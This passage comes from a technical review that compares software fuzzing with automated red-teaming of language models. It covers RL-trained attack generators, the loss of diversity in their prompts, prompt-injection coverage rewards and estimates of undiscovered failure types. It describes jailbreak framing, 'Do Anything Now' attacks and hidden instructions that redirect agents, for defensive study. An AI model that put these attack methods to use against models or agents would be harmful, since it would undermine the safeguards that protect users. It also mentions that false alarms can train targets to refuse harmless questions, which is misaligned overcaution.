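That gives about 10 types after a thousand inputs, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion. With 30 types at each level of rarity instead of one, each doubling of the number of inputs would add 30, but the curve would have the same shape.

The shape changes with other distributions:

- If 20 types each have a chance of 1 in 1,000, the fuzzer finds about 13 of them in the first 1,000 inputs, 17 in 2,000 and nearly all 20 in 5,000. Then it has nothing left to find.
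- If only one type exists, doubling the inputs roughly doubles the chance of finding it, as buying two lottery tickets doubles the chance of winning. This stops being true once that chance is large.
- If probability falls with the square of a type's rank, so that the second type is a quarter as likely as the first and the third a ninth, four times as many inputs find about twice as many types. New types become more expensive, but not exponentially so.

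Böhme and Falk call the halving pattern a power law, but that term more often refers to a decline like the one in the third example, so readers can't tell from the label alone which curve to expect.

The derivation also assumes that the probabilities never change, which is true only of a blackbox fuzzer. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes them whenever it stores a seed, as when storing "bood" made "bad!" much easier to reach. Even so, in the experiment with parallel fuzzers, every fuzzer's coverage rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, though the slope was much steeper for fuzzers that shared their seeds. Feedback reduced the number of machines needed to reach each new branch, but that number still grew exponentially.

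The formula for *S*(*n*) holds for any process that draws independent samples from a fixed source, including a generator that writes prompts. Whether a safety team should expect the logarithmic curve depends on how likely each of its model's failure types is, which these software results can't show.

### Flat curves that are still rising

Most of the runs in *Fuzzing* lasted six hours. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which together took more than a century of processor time. It looked for the point at which coverage stops rising. Coverage at that point would be the fuzzer's reachable coverage, the number of units it could ever exercise.

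Only one program in the paper, a small library called jsoncpp, reached such a ceiling. Plotted against the logarithm of time, coverage was a straight line throughout for 22 programs and after the first hour for seven more. These counts leave two programs unaccounted for, but the paper clearly states that only jsoncpp levelled off.

Anyone who has watched a fuzzer for a week may find this surprising, because coverage usually seems to stop. The reason is the time scale. Take a fuzzer that covers 5,000 branches in its first hour and 500 more each time the running time grows tenfold:

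| Running time | Branches covered | New branches in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 151 |
| 10 hours | 5,500 | 21 |
| 100 hours | 6,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 hours | 6,500 | 0.2 |

This curve rises steeply on the first day and looks flat by the end of the week when plotted on an ordinary time axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line with no sign of leveling off. The next 500 branches can still be found, but finding them takes 900 hours instead of nine. A tester who stops after an hour without finding anything new has learned that discovery is slow, but almost nothing about how much remains, which statisticians have separate methods for estimating.

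Another result from Liyanage and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They examined 138 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, and compared the number of functions covered with the number five months earlier. Coverage had not risen in 72% of the projects, and the median increase in the rest was just over 2%.

This is compatible with a curve that never levels off. For a project that has already run for three years, another five months is only about 6% of the way to the next tenfold increase in running time, measured on a logarithmic scale. The fuzzer in the table would gain about 28 branches in that period. Functions are also coarser units than branches, so many new branches lie inside functions that the fuzzer has already covered. In practice, a team that gains nothing in five months has reached saturation with that setup, even if the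 curve might still rise over 30 years.

### When the program keeps changing

OSS-Fuzz tests projects while people are still writing them, unlike a week-long laboratory run, which tests one fixed version of a program. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million sessions from 878 of these projects. A session typically lasts around ten minutes, and most projects have one a day.

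In the first session, the fuzzers found a bug in 36% of the projects. The share fell to 20% in the second session and dropped below 5% for the first time in the 26th. After that it declined only slightly, with a median of 2.19% over more than 2,000 further sessions. At one session a day, the fuzzers would find a bug in about eight sessions per project per year.

The steep early fall is consistent with a fuzzer clearing a backlog of common bugs. Much of the long tail probably comes from new code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent code changes accounted for 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Fine-tuning also changes the target model in every round, so a safety loop might keep finding new failures. This is only an analogy, and new failures would be only partly welcome, because they would mean that the repairs were causing damage.

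Shirai and colleagues conclude that coverage keeps increasing as sessions accumulate, but this holds better across projects than within individual ones. The median coverage across projects rose steadily, with a rank correlation of 0.962 between coverage and session number. Within individual projects, the median correlation was near zero, at 0.006. Only older projects have reached the later sessions, so part of the overall rise may come from the changing mix of projects.

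Coverage can also fall as a project grows. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the number of lines that the fuzzers ran stayed nearly constant while developers added code, so the percentage of lines covered declined over 2,247 reports. Coverage of a prompt grid also falls when a team adds an axis, because the new axis increases the number of cells to fill.

The researchers also compared coverage before and after each session. It changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug and 39% of those that didn't. Most of these changes were increases, but coverage fell in 28% of the sessions with a bug. Shirai and colleagues attribute the drops to large code changes. Those code changes could also have introduced the bugs, so the comparison doesn't show that the fuzzers found them because coverage rose.

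### Coverage and bugs can run out separately

Groce and Regehr, two software-testing researchers, point out in *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing* that a fuzzer can stop finding new coverage, new bugs, or both. Each combination calls for a different response:

| | Still finding new bugs | No longer finding new bugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage still rising** | Keep going | The fuzzer is collecting uninteresting novelty. Stop counting the parts of the program that produce it |
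| **Coverage flat** | The coverage measure is too coarse. Use a finer one, restart, or add seeds from another fuzzer | Change the fuzzer or test something else |

The case in the top right cell is common when AFL tests a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. AFL can go on for weeks storing files that the compiler rejects in slightly different ways. Each file reaches a new path, but few lead to interesting bugs. A generator rewarded for neuron coverage could get stuck in the same way, since harmless prompts easily raise neuron coverage.

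In the bottom left cell, a tester who relied on coverage would stop too early. Suppose a program crashes only when it runs two functions in a particular order. Once the fuzzer has covered every edge in both functions, running them in a new order adds no coverage, but random mutation may still find the crash.

Groce and Regehr give two possible reasons why a fuzzer stops finding new bugs. The remaining bugs may be too rare to find within any reasonable budget, as in the calculation of *S*(*n*), or the fuzzer may be unable to produce the inputs that trigger them. For example, Csmith, a program that generates random C code to test compilers, never writes code that compares strings, so it could run forever without finding a bug in how a compiler handles string comparison.

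Groce and Regehr think an input that the fuzzer can't produce is a better problem to have than a bug that it rarely triggers. A tester can often spot the missing input from a gap in coverage, then add the missing feature or a seed that contains it. With a rare bug, nobody knows which change to the fuzzer would trigger it more often, so adjusting the settings is mostly guesswork.

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives two examples of code that a fuzzer didn't reach. GStreamer, a media framework, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. It had only two fuzzing programs, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they covered about 19% of its code. In the other example, a document viewer relied on a library, DjVuLibre, that the OSS-Fuzz build left out. The library had a critical vulnerability, but fuzzing that build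 could not have found it or even shown a gap in coverage there.

The obstacle is often the harness, or fuzz driver, a small piece of code that passes each input to the program under test. If the harness never calls a function, no input can test that function. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023) studied the conditions that stop fuzzers from getting further and found that most of the main ones had no direct connection to the input. A later classification, which Shirai and colleagues cite, traced 61.7% of such obstacles to the driver's design. Removing them takes human effort. *InsightQL* (Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps developers find and remove them, and reports coverage gains of up to 13.90% on 14 libraries.

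### Breaking a plateau: the Solidity compiler

Groce and several colleagues fuzzed solc, the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Others had already fuzzed it with AFL, and OSS-Fuzz had tested it since January 2019. The campaign went through several plateaus in 2020:

1. In early February, the fuzzer found a few bugs and then nothing new for several days.
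2. On 21 February, the team added new mutation operators, and the number of bug reports jumped at once.
3. After another long gap, the team merged every interesting file from all earlier runs into one corpus. More than a month of fuzzing and over a billion compilations produced a few more bugs.
4. On 14 May, the team widened the seeds from the compiler's syntax tests to all the Solidity files in its test folders. This brought another group of bugs.

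AFL's usual changes to single bits and bytes turn most source code into nonsense, which the compiler rejects before running its more complicated parts. The new operators worked because they make changes that a programmer might make, such as deleting a line, swapping two arguments or replacing "if" with "while". *Breaking the Solidity Compiler with a Fuzzer* (2020), an account of the campaign by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the share of generated files that compiled rose by more than 10%. In terms of *S*(*n*), the operators raised the probabilities of bugs that had been too rare to find.

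The new seeds dealt with the other cause. Some of them contained an instruction that switches on the SMT checker, a component that tries to prove properties of a program, and one such file was enough for AFL to reach it. None of the earlier seeds had the instruction, and AFL had practically no chance of writing it unaided, so a billion compilations might never have reached the checker. The word "SMTChecker" alone has ten characters, which random bytes would match once in 2⁸⁰ tries. If the compiler checks the whole word at once, a partial match produces no new coverage for AFL to build on.

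More machines wouldn't necessarily have replaced the month-long run either. Reaching some of the bugs took many successive mutations of an original seed. A million fuzzers that each run briefly can try many first mutations, but they may never get far from the seeds.

This was a single campaign with no control group, and the compiler was changing during it. Groce, van Tonder and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison on four compilers (*Making No-Fuss Compiler Fuzzing Effective*, 2022). Fuzzers with the new operators typically found more distinct bugs in the same time than fuzzers without them, even though they ran fewer inputs. They also consistently found bugs that the ordinary fuzzers missed.

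The campaign kept finding bugs after the first few months. Trail of Bits' *A Year in the Life of a Compiler Fuzzing Campaign* (2021) counts 74 reports, 67 of them confirmed as bugs, with 21 submitted since the previous December. After 30 days of running, AFL still found a new path every hour or two. The team regularly moved to the latest version of the compiler, and there their fuzzer sometimes almost immediately found bugs that were hard for the methods in OSS-Fuzz to find.

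### Random configurations and finer signals

Random choices can make tests alike. If a program colours each pixel of an image black or white by tossing a coin, every image looks like the same grey noise. Swarm testing, which Groce and Regehr call perhaps the closest thing to a free lunch, avoids this by randomly reconfiguring the generator before each test.

Suppose a program stores items in a stack and crashes after 20 "add" commands in a row. If a generator writes 20 commands per test, choosing "add" or "remove" with equal probability, about one test in a million triggers the crash. If the generator first flips a coin for each command to decide whether the test can use it, a quarter of the tests have only "add" available, and all of those crash. Because the available commands change from test to test, no single set of commands has to be right for every bug.

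Switching to a different fuzzer has a similar effect on a larger scale. Groce and Regehr have often seen a second fuzzer find many bugs in a program after the first had almost stopped finding any. The second fuzzer may often trigger bugs that the first rarely does, though it will eventually slow down too.

Finer coverage signals help when the fuzzer has already covered every edge it can reach. In the GitHub article's example, a web server divides by a number calculated from the request. If the request's padding field is exactly 4,312, the divisor is zero and the server crashes. The fuzzer had run this function 1,910 times without hitting that value, and trying other values added no edge coverage. Value coverage also tracks which ranges a variable has fallen into, so the fuzzer adds an input with an unusual padding value to the corpus. Context-sensitive coverage records what ran just before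 each edge, which helps find bugs that depend on execution order.

These signals produce far more units to track. According to the abstract of *Rich coverage signal and the consequences for scaling*, a keynote talk on the fuzzing engine Centipede, they can drastically increase the computing power a fuzzer needs, but they also uncovered bugs that had otherwise stayed hidden. The GitHub author recommends value coverage only for a few variables that an attacker can control and that affect critical operations. When units are too fine, nearly every input counts as new, which is also the drawback of the patterns of top neurons in a transformer.

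### Language models as mutators

A language model can read the condition that blocks a fuzzer and write an input to satisfy it. Lin, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this in *R1-Fuzz*. Their system runs a seed, finds a nearby branch that no input has taken, and gives the model the source code leading to it. The model's reward in training depended on how close its input came to the branch, so it could learn from near misses.

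In the Solidity compiler, one such branch runs only when a program copies a structured record from temporary memory to permanent storage. To reach it, an input has to define the record, create both copies with matching types and assign one to the other. Conventional fuzzers never reached it in the team's experiments, but the model did, helped by a comment in the source code and the function names. Across all programs tested, the system achieved up to 75% more coverage than existing fuzzers and found 29 new vulnerabilities.

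Running a language model is much slower than flipping bits, so it makes sense to save it for when the faster method stalls. *FuzzPilot* (2026) describes a system that waits until the number of new paths found over a set period falls below a threshold. A language model then proposes new mutators, dictionaries or seeds. The system tries each proposal in a short separate run and measures how much coverage it adds.

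Newer models can also search for bugs without a fuzzer's loop. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described how the model Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities in projects that others had fuzzed for years. One was in CGIF, a GIF library that assumed compressed data is always smaller than the original. The model found a way to fill the compression algorithm's table so that the output would be larger than the input. Tests could cover every line and branch of the library and still miss this bug, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations.

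Two months later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model, which searches differently from a fuzzer, had found many bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed media libraries. Triggering it requires a video frame with 65,536 slices, while real videos use a handful. They also ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. It produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity tiers, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6.

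Much of this success depends on source code that a model can read. A language model under test has no comparable text showing when it will reply unsafely, so a generator of test prompts has to infer this from the model's replies or activations.

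## Does feedback keep generated test prompts from becoming repetitive?

A fuzzer keeps its seeds in a file, so repeated success with one kind of input can't erase the others. Many generators of safety prompts are instead language models trained by reinforcement learning, which keep what they have learned in their weights. Each update makes rewarded prompts more likely and other prompts less likely. After enough updates, a generator may almost never write a kind of prompt that it wrote easily at the start. Whether and how fast this happens depends partly on what the developers reward.

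### Success, novelty and coverage

A success reward pays for a prompt if the judge labels the reply unsafe. A novelty reward pays more the further a prompt is from earlier ones, usually in wording or embedding distance. A coverage reward pays when a prompt exercises a unit, such as a feature or a category, that no earlier prompt has exercised. Suppose a generator has already found many working prompts of type A and none of type B, and the coverage units are the types:

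| New prompt | Success | Novelty | New coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, familiar wording, unsafe reply | Yes | Low | No |
| Type A, unusual wording, unsafe reply | Yes | High | No |
| Type B, unsafe reply | Yes | Usually high | Yes |
| Type B, safe reply | No | Usually high | Yes |

To see why success alone leads to repetition, suppose that type A draws an unsafe reply 30% of the time and type B 20% of the time. Several of the generators below learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the generator writes a group of prompts for the same harmful request and compares their rewards. Each prompt gets a score, its advantage:

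advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group of 20 prompts has ten of type A and ten of type B, and three of type A and two of type B succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The scores add up to +1.15 for type A and −1.15 for type B. Training therefore pushes the generator away from type B, even though a fifth of those prompts succeeded.

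The effect compounds with each update. If an update changed the two shares in proportion to their success rates, the ratio of A to B would grow by half each time. Type A would make up 98% of the prompts after 10 updates, and only about one prompt in 17,000 would be type B after 24. The overall success rate would rise from 25% to nearly 30%, so a developer watching only that figure would think the search was going well.

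### Generators trained on success

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported this kind of narrowing in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which used GRPO to train a generator and a target in alternation. Their generator also earned rewards for coherence and for following a given attack strategy, but not for variety. They measured diversity in a simpler setting, training generators for 200 steps against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. The resulting prompts nearly always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

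Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to reduce repetition by adjusting token entropy, a measure of how evenly the generator spreads its probability over possible next words. A bonus for higher entropy raised the average embedding distance between prompts for the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. Some prompts now mentioned a documentary or a training course instead of a novel, but they still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. The other method, which balances the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, barely changed either measure. Making a generator's word choices less predictable evidently doesn't make it use different strategies.

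Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow training also affected the target. After co-training, between 24.0% and 25.7% of the attacks in a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks still worked, down from 39.3%. The same targets resisted several other test sets much better. But they didn't train a target against a more varied generator, so this explanation remains untested.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the narrowing and measure it from the start of training. The generator was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round began with two GRPO updates to the generator. Before each update, the generator wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier judged the target's replies. The reward was 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise. After the second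 update, the target trained on up to 64 of the successful prompts, paired with refusals, and on 32 harmless prompts that it should still answer.

After every update, Tava also had the generator write eight prompts for each of 26 other harmful requests, and compared their embeddings. The distance between two prompts is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the diversity ratio is:

ratio = (mean distance between the current prompts for a request, summed over requests) / (the same sum for the untrained generator)

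A ratio of 1 means that the prompts are as varied as they were before training. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, which gives a ratio of 0.60. Tava's checks used a fresh batch of prompts every four rounds:

| | Run 1: ratio, success | Run 2: ratio, success | Run 3: ratio, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00, 4% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
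| Round 4 | 1.08, 42% | 0.84, 4% | 0.79, 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67, 92% | 0.77, 38% | 0.79, 58% |
| Round 12 | 0.63, 85% | 0.61, 58% | 0.63, 77% |

Success here is the share of requests whose first prompt worked against the original, untrained target. It rose greatly in all three runs, though not at every check. The fall from 92% to 85% in the first run was a difference of two requests out of 26.

The prompts became more varied at first and more alike later. The ratio reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and 1.66 after two in the second, and later fell below 1 in both. By round 12, after 24 generator updates and 12 target updates, each generator's prompts had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread.

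Automatic labelling of strategies shows that hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, grew from 14.4% of successful prompts in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. Its final share ranged from 79% in the first run to 32% in the third, where successes came from several strategies. Yet the diversity ratio fell by the same amount in both runs. Prompts can evidently grow more alike within each strategy even when the mix of strategies stays fairly balanced. A coverage measure with seven broad categories would miss much of that loss of diversity.

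Some of the decline occurred because the generators wrote longer prompts as training went on, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only prompts of similar length raised the final ratios to between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava decided to stop after seeing the results of update 22, when all three runs were clearly below 0.75, the threshold chosen in advance. That choice could exaggerate the final loss of diversity, although the ratio had been falling for some time. The more serious limitation is that all three runs used the same method. Without a run that rewarded diversity or kept the target fixed, Tava couldn't determine what caused the narrowing.

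### With and without a changing target

Retraining the target might explain the repetition. As the target learns to refuse some prompts, fewer kinds would still work, and the generator would concentrate on those. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested this explanation by keeping the target fixed in one run. Another run retrained the target but halved the generator's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

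| | Target retrained | Target fixed | Target retrained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity ratio after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity ratio after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with a ratio below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful prompts after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The generator's prompts became less varied sooner against the fixed target, so retraining the target can't have caused the loss of variety. Retraining delayed that loss by about six updates but didn't prevent it. The exact delay is uncertain because each setting had only one run, and the ratios of the first two runs in the table differed by 0.16 before the first target update, when their settings were still identical. Still, the three earlier runs with retrained targets had ratios of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates, all well above 0.496.

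Halving the learning rate seemed to preserve more variety, but the generator also learned less. When Tava compared the runs at points where 50% to 60% of prompts succeeded, the average ratio was 0.71 with half the normal learning rate and 0.87 with the normal rate and a retrained target. Each average covers at most four measurements.

Tava's records from inside the loop closely resemble the example with types A and B. In the last four updates of the run with a retrained target, between 83% and 88% of the training prompts began with the same four words. Late in that run, prompts with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The generator had almost stopped writing the other prompts, even though they worked nearly as often.

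In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful prompts were also more alike than the full batch they came from, so a generator that imitates its successes should become more repetitive. But Tava didn't measure whether an update made the rewarded prompts more likely, and in the earlier runs, a strategy's share of the successes was almost unrelated to how much the generator used it next. A generator may also succeed more with a pattern because it has practised it, in which case part of the successful prompts' extra similarity would be a result of repetition rather than a cause.

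Stopping training early is an easy way to keep the prompts varied. By update 8 in the run with a retrained target, the generator could break 24 of the 26 requests within eight attempts, and its diversity ratio was 1.105. Further training made each attempt more likely to succeed but reduced variety, which matters more to a developer who wants varied training data.

### Removing the reward and resetting the generator

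Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, used retraining deliberately to widen the search. They began with a generator trained as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of settling on the best one. The desired probability of a prompt *x* is:

*P*(*x*) ∝ *P*₀(*x*) × e^(*s*(*x*)/β)

Here *P*₀ is the probability under a reference model, which keeps the text natural, *s* is the judge's estimate of how likely the reply is to be harmful, and β sets how much the score matters. Yun and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes an easy prompt that scores 0.9 e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as an equally natural but harder one that scores 0.3. A GFlowNet can therefore still generate almost only easy prompts. But if the developer retrains the target so that the easy prompt scores only 0.1, the harder one becomes about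 seven times as likely as the easy one.

*Active Attacks* adds this retraining to the search:

1. The generator trains for 1,000 steps, and the system stores every prompt whose reply the judge scores as harmful enough.
2. The target trains to refuse the stored prompts.
3. The system resets the generator to its starting weights and clears its memory of recent prompts, but keeps the main store.
4. The search starts again against the retrained target, up to a total of 5,000 steps.
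5. A final generator trains on the prompts from all the rounds.

The main store works somewhat like a fuzzer's corpus, since it keeps what a generator found even after the system resets that generator. Variety rose with each round and levelled off after five rounds.

To compare methods, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each, trained the original target to refuse them, and attacked it with prompts from six methods. The defence rate is the share of attack prompts that failed to draw a harmful reply. Averaged over four targets and three runs, it was:

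| Source of the training prompts | Average defence rate |
|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 39.59% |
| Generator trained on success alone | 81.48% |
| Generator with a novelty reward | 82.86% |
| GFlowNet | 91.00% |
| GFlowNet with *Active Attacks* | 99.71% |

The averages understate the differences between the methods because two of the six attack sets came from simple methods whose prompts failed about 98% of the time even without fine-tuning. Without those two sets, attacks failed about 10% of the time against the original targets, 87% after fine-tuning with data from the GFlowNet and 99.7% after fine-tuning with data from *Active Attacks*.

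Cross-attacks show the difference more directly. After the smallest target was trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts, prompts from *Active Attacks* succeeded against it 31.28% of the time. The reverse attack succeeded only 0.07% of the time. The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400 times, but with such a small denominator, one or two more successes could change the ratio greatly. The averages over all four targets, 28.14% and 0.24%, support the same conclusion. The extra fine-tuning added 1 hour 18 minutes, or 6%, to about 22.5 hours.

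These models were small, however, with 1.5 billion parameters in the generator and up to about 7 billion in the targets. Prompts could have at most 20 tokens and replies at most 30, which leaves little room for an elaborate jailbreak. The prompts did help Yun and colleagues train larger models, of up to 70 billion parameters, which reached defence rates of at least 97%. But all the attacks came from generators that had never trained against the final models. Rainbow Teaming showed that a repaired model can do much worse against a fresh search than against old attacks.

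The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplied both the reward and the main test results. Yun and colleagues also tried a second classifier, and the prompts were again somewhat more varied with *Active Attacks* than without it. But in the main setup, the search can still exploit the classifier's false alarms, and the target is then trained to refuse the harmless prompts that triggered them. One of the prompts they print is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus. Scores barely changed on the six general benchmarks they used to check for side effects, but none of these measures over-refusal.

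### Why retraining helped more in one study

Tava's retraining only postponed the loss of variety, while in *Active Attacks* variety grew from round to round. The two methods differ in several ways:

| | Tava | *Active Attacks* |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's aim | Succeed as often as possible | Write prompts in proportion to their reward |
| Retraining of the target | About 12 small steps each time | 200 steps with large batches each time |
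| Generator after retraining | Continues from its current weights | Starts again |
| Harmful request | Given | Chosen by the generator |
| What the researchers measure | The current generator's prompts for each request | Prompts from a generator trained on all rounds |

The strength of the retraining probably matters a lot. In Tava's follow-up, prompts that resembled a recent success did about 14 percentage points better than others just after a target update, and 13 points better when the target hadn't changed. The updates evidently didn't stop the patterns the generator was exploiting from working, which was the purpose of the retraining in *Active Attacks*.

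There is no direct evidence for the other differences, but the two-type example shows how they could matter. Suppose type A makes up 98% of the prompts, and retraining then cuts its success rate from 30% to 5% while type B's stays at 20%. Type B's share then quadruples relative to type A's at each update, and type B overtakes type A after three updates. If retraining cut type A's rate only to 25%, type A's share would keep growing.

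Even the stronger retraining may come too late. When type B is down to one prompt in 17,000, a generator that writes 1,536 prompts per update produces a type B prompt only about every 11 updates, so retraining has almost none to reward. Resetting the generator immediately brings type B back to half of the prompts. Yun and colleagues always combined the reset with retraining, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Without retraining, the new generator might just return to type A.

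The studies may also disagree partly because they measured different things. After type B overtakes type A, the generator concentrates on type B, so its current prompts may be as repetitive as before, even though the stored collection now contains both types. Tava measured the current generator, whereas Yun and colleagues measured one trained on the whole collection, which is closer to what matters for training data.

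### When new wording counts as novelty

A novelty reward acts on the generator directly, but it depends on a good measure of difference. In the *Active Attacks* comparison, the novelty reward was higher for prompts whose embeddings were further apart. The prompts from the generator trained with it were fairly spread out by that measure, yet all the examples Yun and colleagues print concern weaknesses in computer networks. The GFlowNet's examples are all about finding where someone lives. Yun and colleagues therefore also compared the prompts' harm categories, and by this measure only *Active Attacks* produced much variety.

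*CoFiBreak* (2026) shows that embedding distance can also mislead because it mixes up a prompt's attack strategy with its request. Two prompts that use the same trick to request a forged document and a stolen password may be far apart, while two that use different tricks to make the same request may be close together. *CoFiBreak* instead rewards a generator for using different strategies from a fixed list and for varying the content in ways that don't depend on the request. Against several leading models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the best competing method. The reward costs about $24 in model calls per training run, but it can't detect strategies that aren't on the list.

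Adding a diversity term can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), one generator trained with the term wrote more varied prompts and succeeded more often on unfamiliar kinds of request, but slightly less often on familiar ones. When the term was added for another target, using different settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and almost no attacks succeeded. The paper does not explain the collapse.

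### Rewarding unfamiliar strategies

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, came closer to a fuzzer's coverage feedback. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads while working for someone else. Their system builds a dictionary of strategies as the search proceeds:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
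2. The system turns the descriptions into embeddings and finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them.
3. For each new attack, another model rates how fully the known strategies explain it, on a scale that the system converts to a score *E* from 0 to 1.
4. The system regularly rebuilds the dictionary, adding unfamiliar strategies and keeping the old ones.

The coverage reward is:

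coverage reward = *S* × (1 − *E*)

Here *S* is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost completely, with *E* = 0.9, scores 0.1, while a successful but unfamiliar one with *E* = 0.2 scores 0.8. Rewording an old attack or reusing a strategy from much earlier in the search should therefore score low.

A failed attack earns no coverage reward, even if its strategy is new. He et al. chose this rule to keep the generator from collecting rewards for gibberish, but the generator also gets no credit for a promising failure like the fuzzer's "bood".

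He et al. compared their generator with two others, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both already had ways to encourage varied text, RL-Hammer through differences in wording or embeddings and PISmith through token entropy. RL-Hammer's developers had found that a generator could satisfy their diversity rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To see whether each search kept finding new strategies, He and colleagues built a dictionary from its successful attacks at regular intervals and tested how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. Against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or drifted down after the first two intervals. With the coverage reward, the score reached about 0.60. The comparison somewhat favours the coverage-reward method because its generator was trained on the same kind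 of score, but the attacks being explained came from elsewhere.

The defence results support the finding. He and colleagues trained the agent on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of correct behaviour. They then attacked it on 40 tasks with three methods it hadn't trained against. The table gives the success rate of the most effective method for the Qwen3 agent.

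| Generator | Attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| *PIPETTE* | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

PISmith collected far more successful attacks than RL-Hammer, but the agent trained on them by reinforcement learning was easier to attack, so more successes don't guarantee better training data. The coverage reward also gave the lowest rates on Llama-3.1-8B, at 10.0% and 5.0%. Each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

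This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The *PIPETTE* collection was the largest, the methods sampled their prompts differently, and describing and rating strategies takes extra model calls. The target was also trained only after the search, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coverage reward would keep producing new strategies over repeated rounds of search and training.

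None of these studies compares success, novelty and coverage rewards over several rounds of retraining with equal compute. A fair comparison would start every version from the same generator and target, give each the same amount of compute, including what is used to measure novelty or coverage, and count distinct failure types both in each round and in the whole collection. It would also need several runs of each version, because the early diversity ratios in Tava's three original runs, which differed only in their random seeds, varied by more than most of the effects in question.

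## Can we estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered?

When a search stops turning up new failures, the list of failure types may be nearly complete, or the missing types may be rare. Ecologists face the same problem when they have sorted thousands of insects from a rain forest into species and want to estimate how many species they missed. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies their statistical methods to fuzzing, treating each test input as a caught insect and each path through the program as a species. For a language model, each prompt would be an insect and each failure type a species, with "safe reply" as one extra, very common species.

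The method relies on rare types of failure, because finding many types only once suggests that the search has narrowly missed others. A type that has turned up 500 times is almost no help in estimating what is missing. Let *f*₁ be the number of types that exactly one prompt has exposed, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two have.

### Two estimates from the rare types

Suppose a generator has written 10,000 prompts and exposed 300 failure types, with *f*₁ = 40 and *f*₂ = 20. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt exposes a new type is:

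*f*₁/*n* = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

Finding the next new type should therefore take about 1/0.004, or 250, prompts. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate from wartime work on the Enigma codes. It works because any of the 10,000 prompts could equally have come last. The last prompt exposes a new type only if no other prompt has exposed the same one, and that is true of 40 prompts in 10,000. The estimated probability of 0.4% has a standard error of about √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, or 0.09 percentage points, so the true number of prompts needed could easily be anywhere from 170 to 450.

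The second formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number of types. With *S* types found so far, it is:

*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 300 + 1,600/40 = 340

At least 40 types therefore remain. The formula is exact if all the rare types are equally likely. Suppose each turns up λ times on average in 10,000 prompts. The numbers of types that turn up zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Since 40 types turned up once and 20 twice, λ is 1, and 40 types never turned up. Each of those 40 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up per prompt, for a total of 0.4%, which agrees with the Good-Turing estimate.

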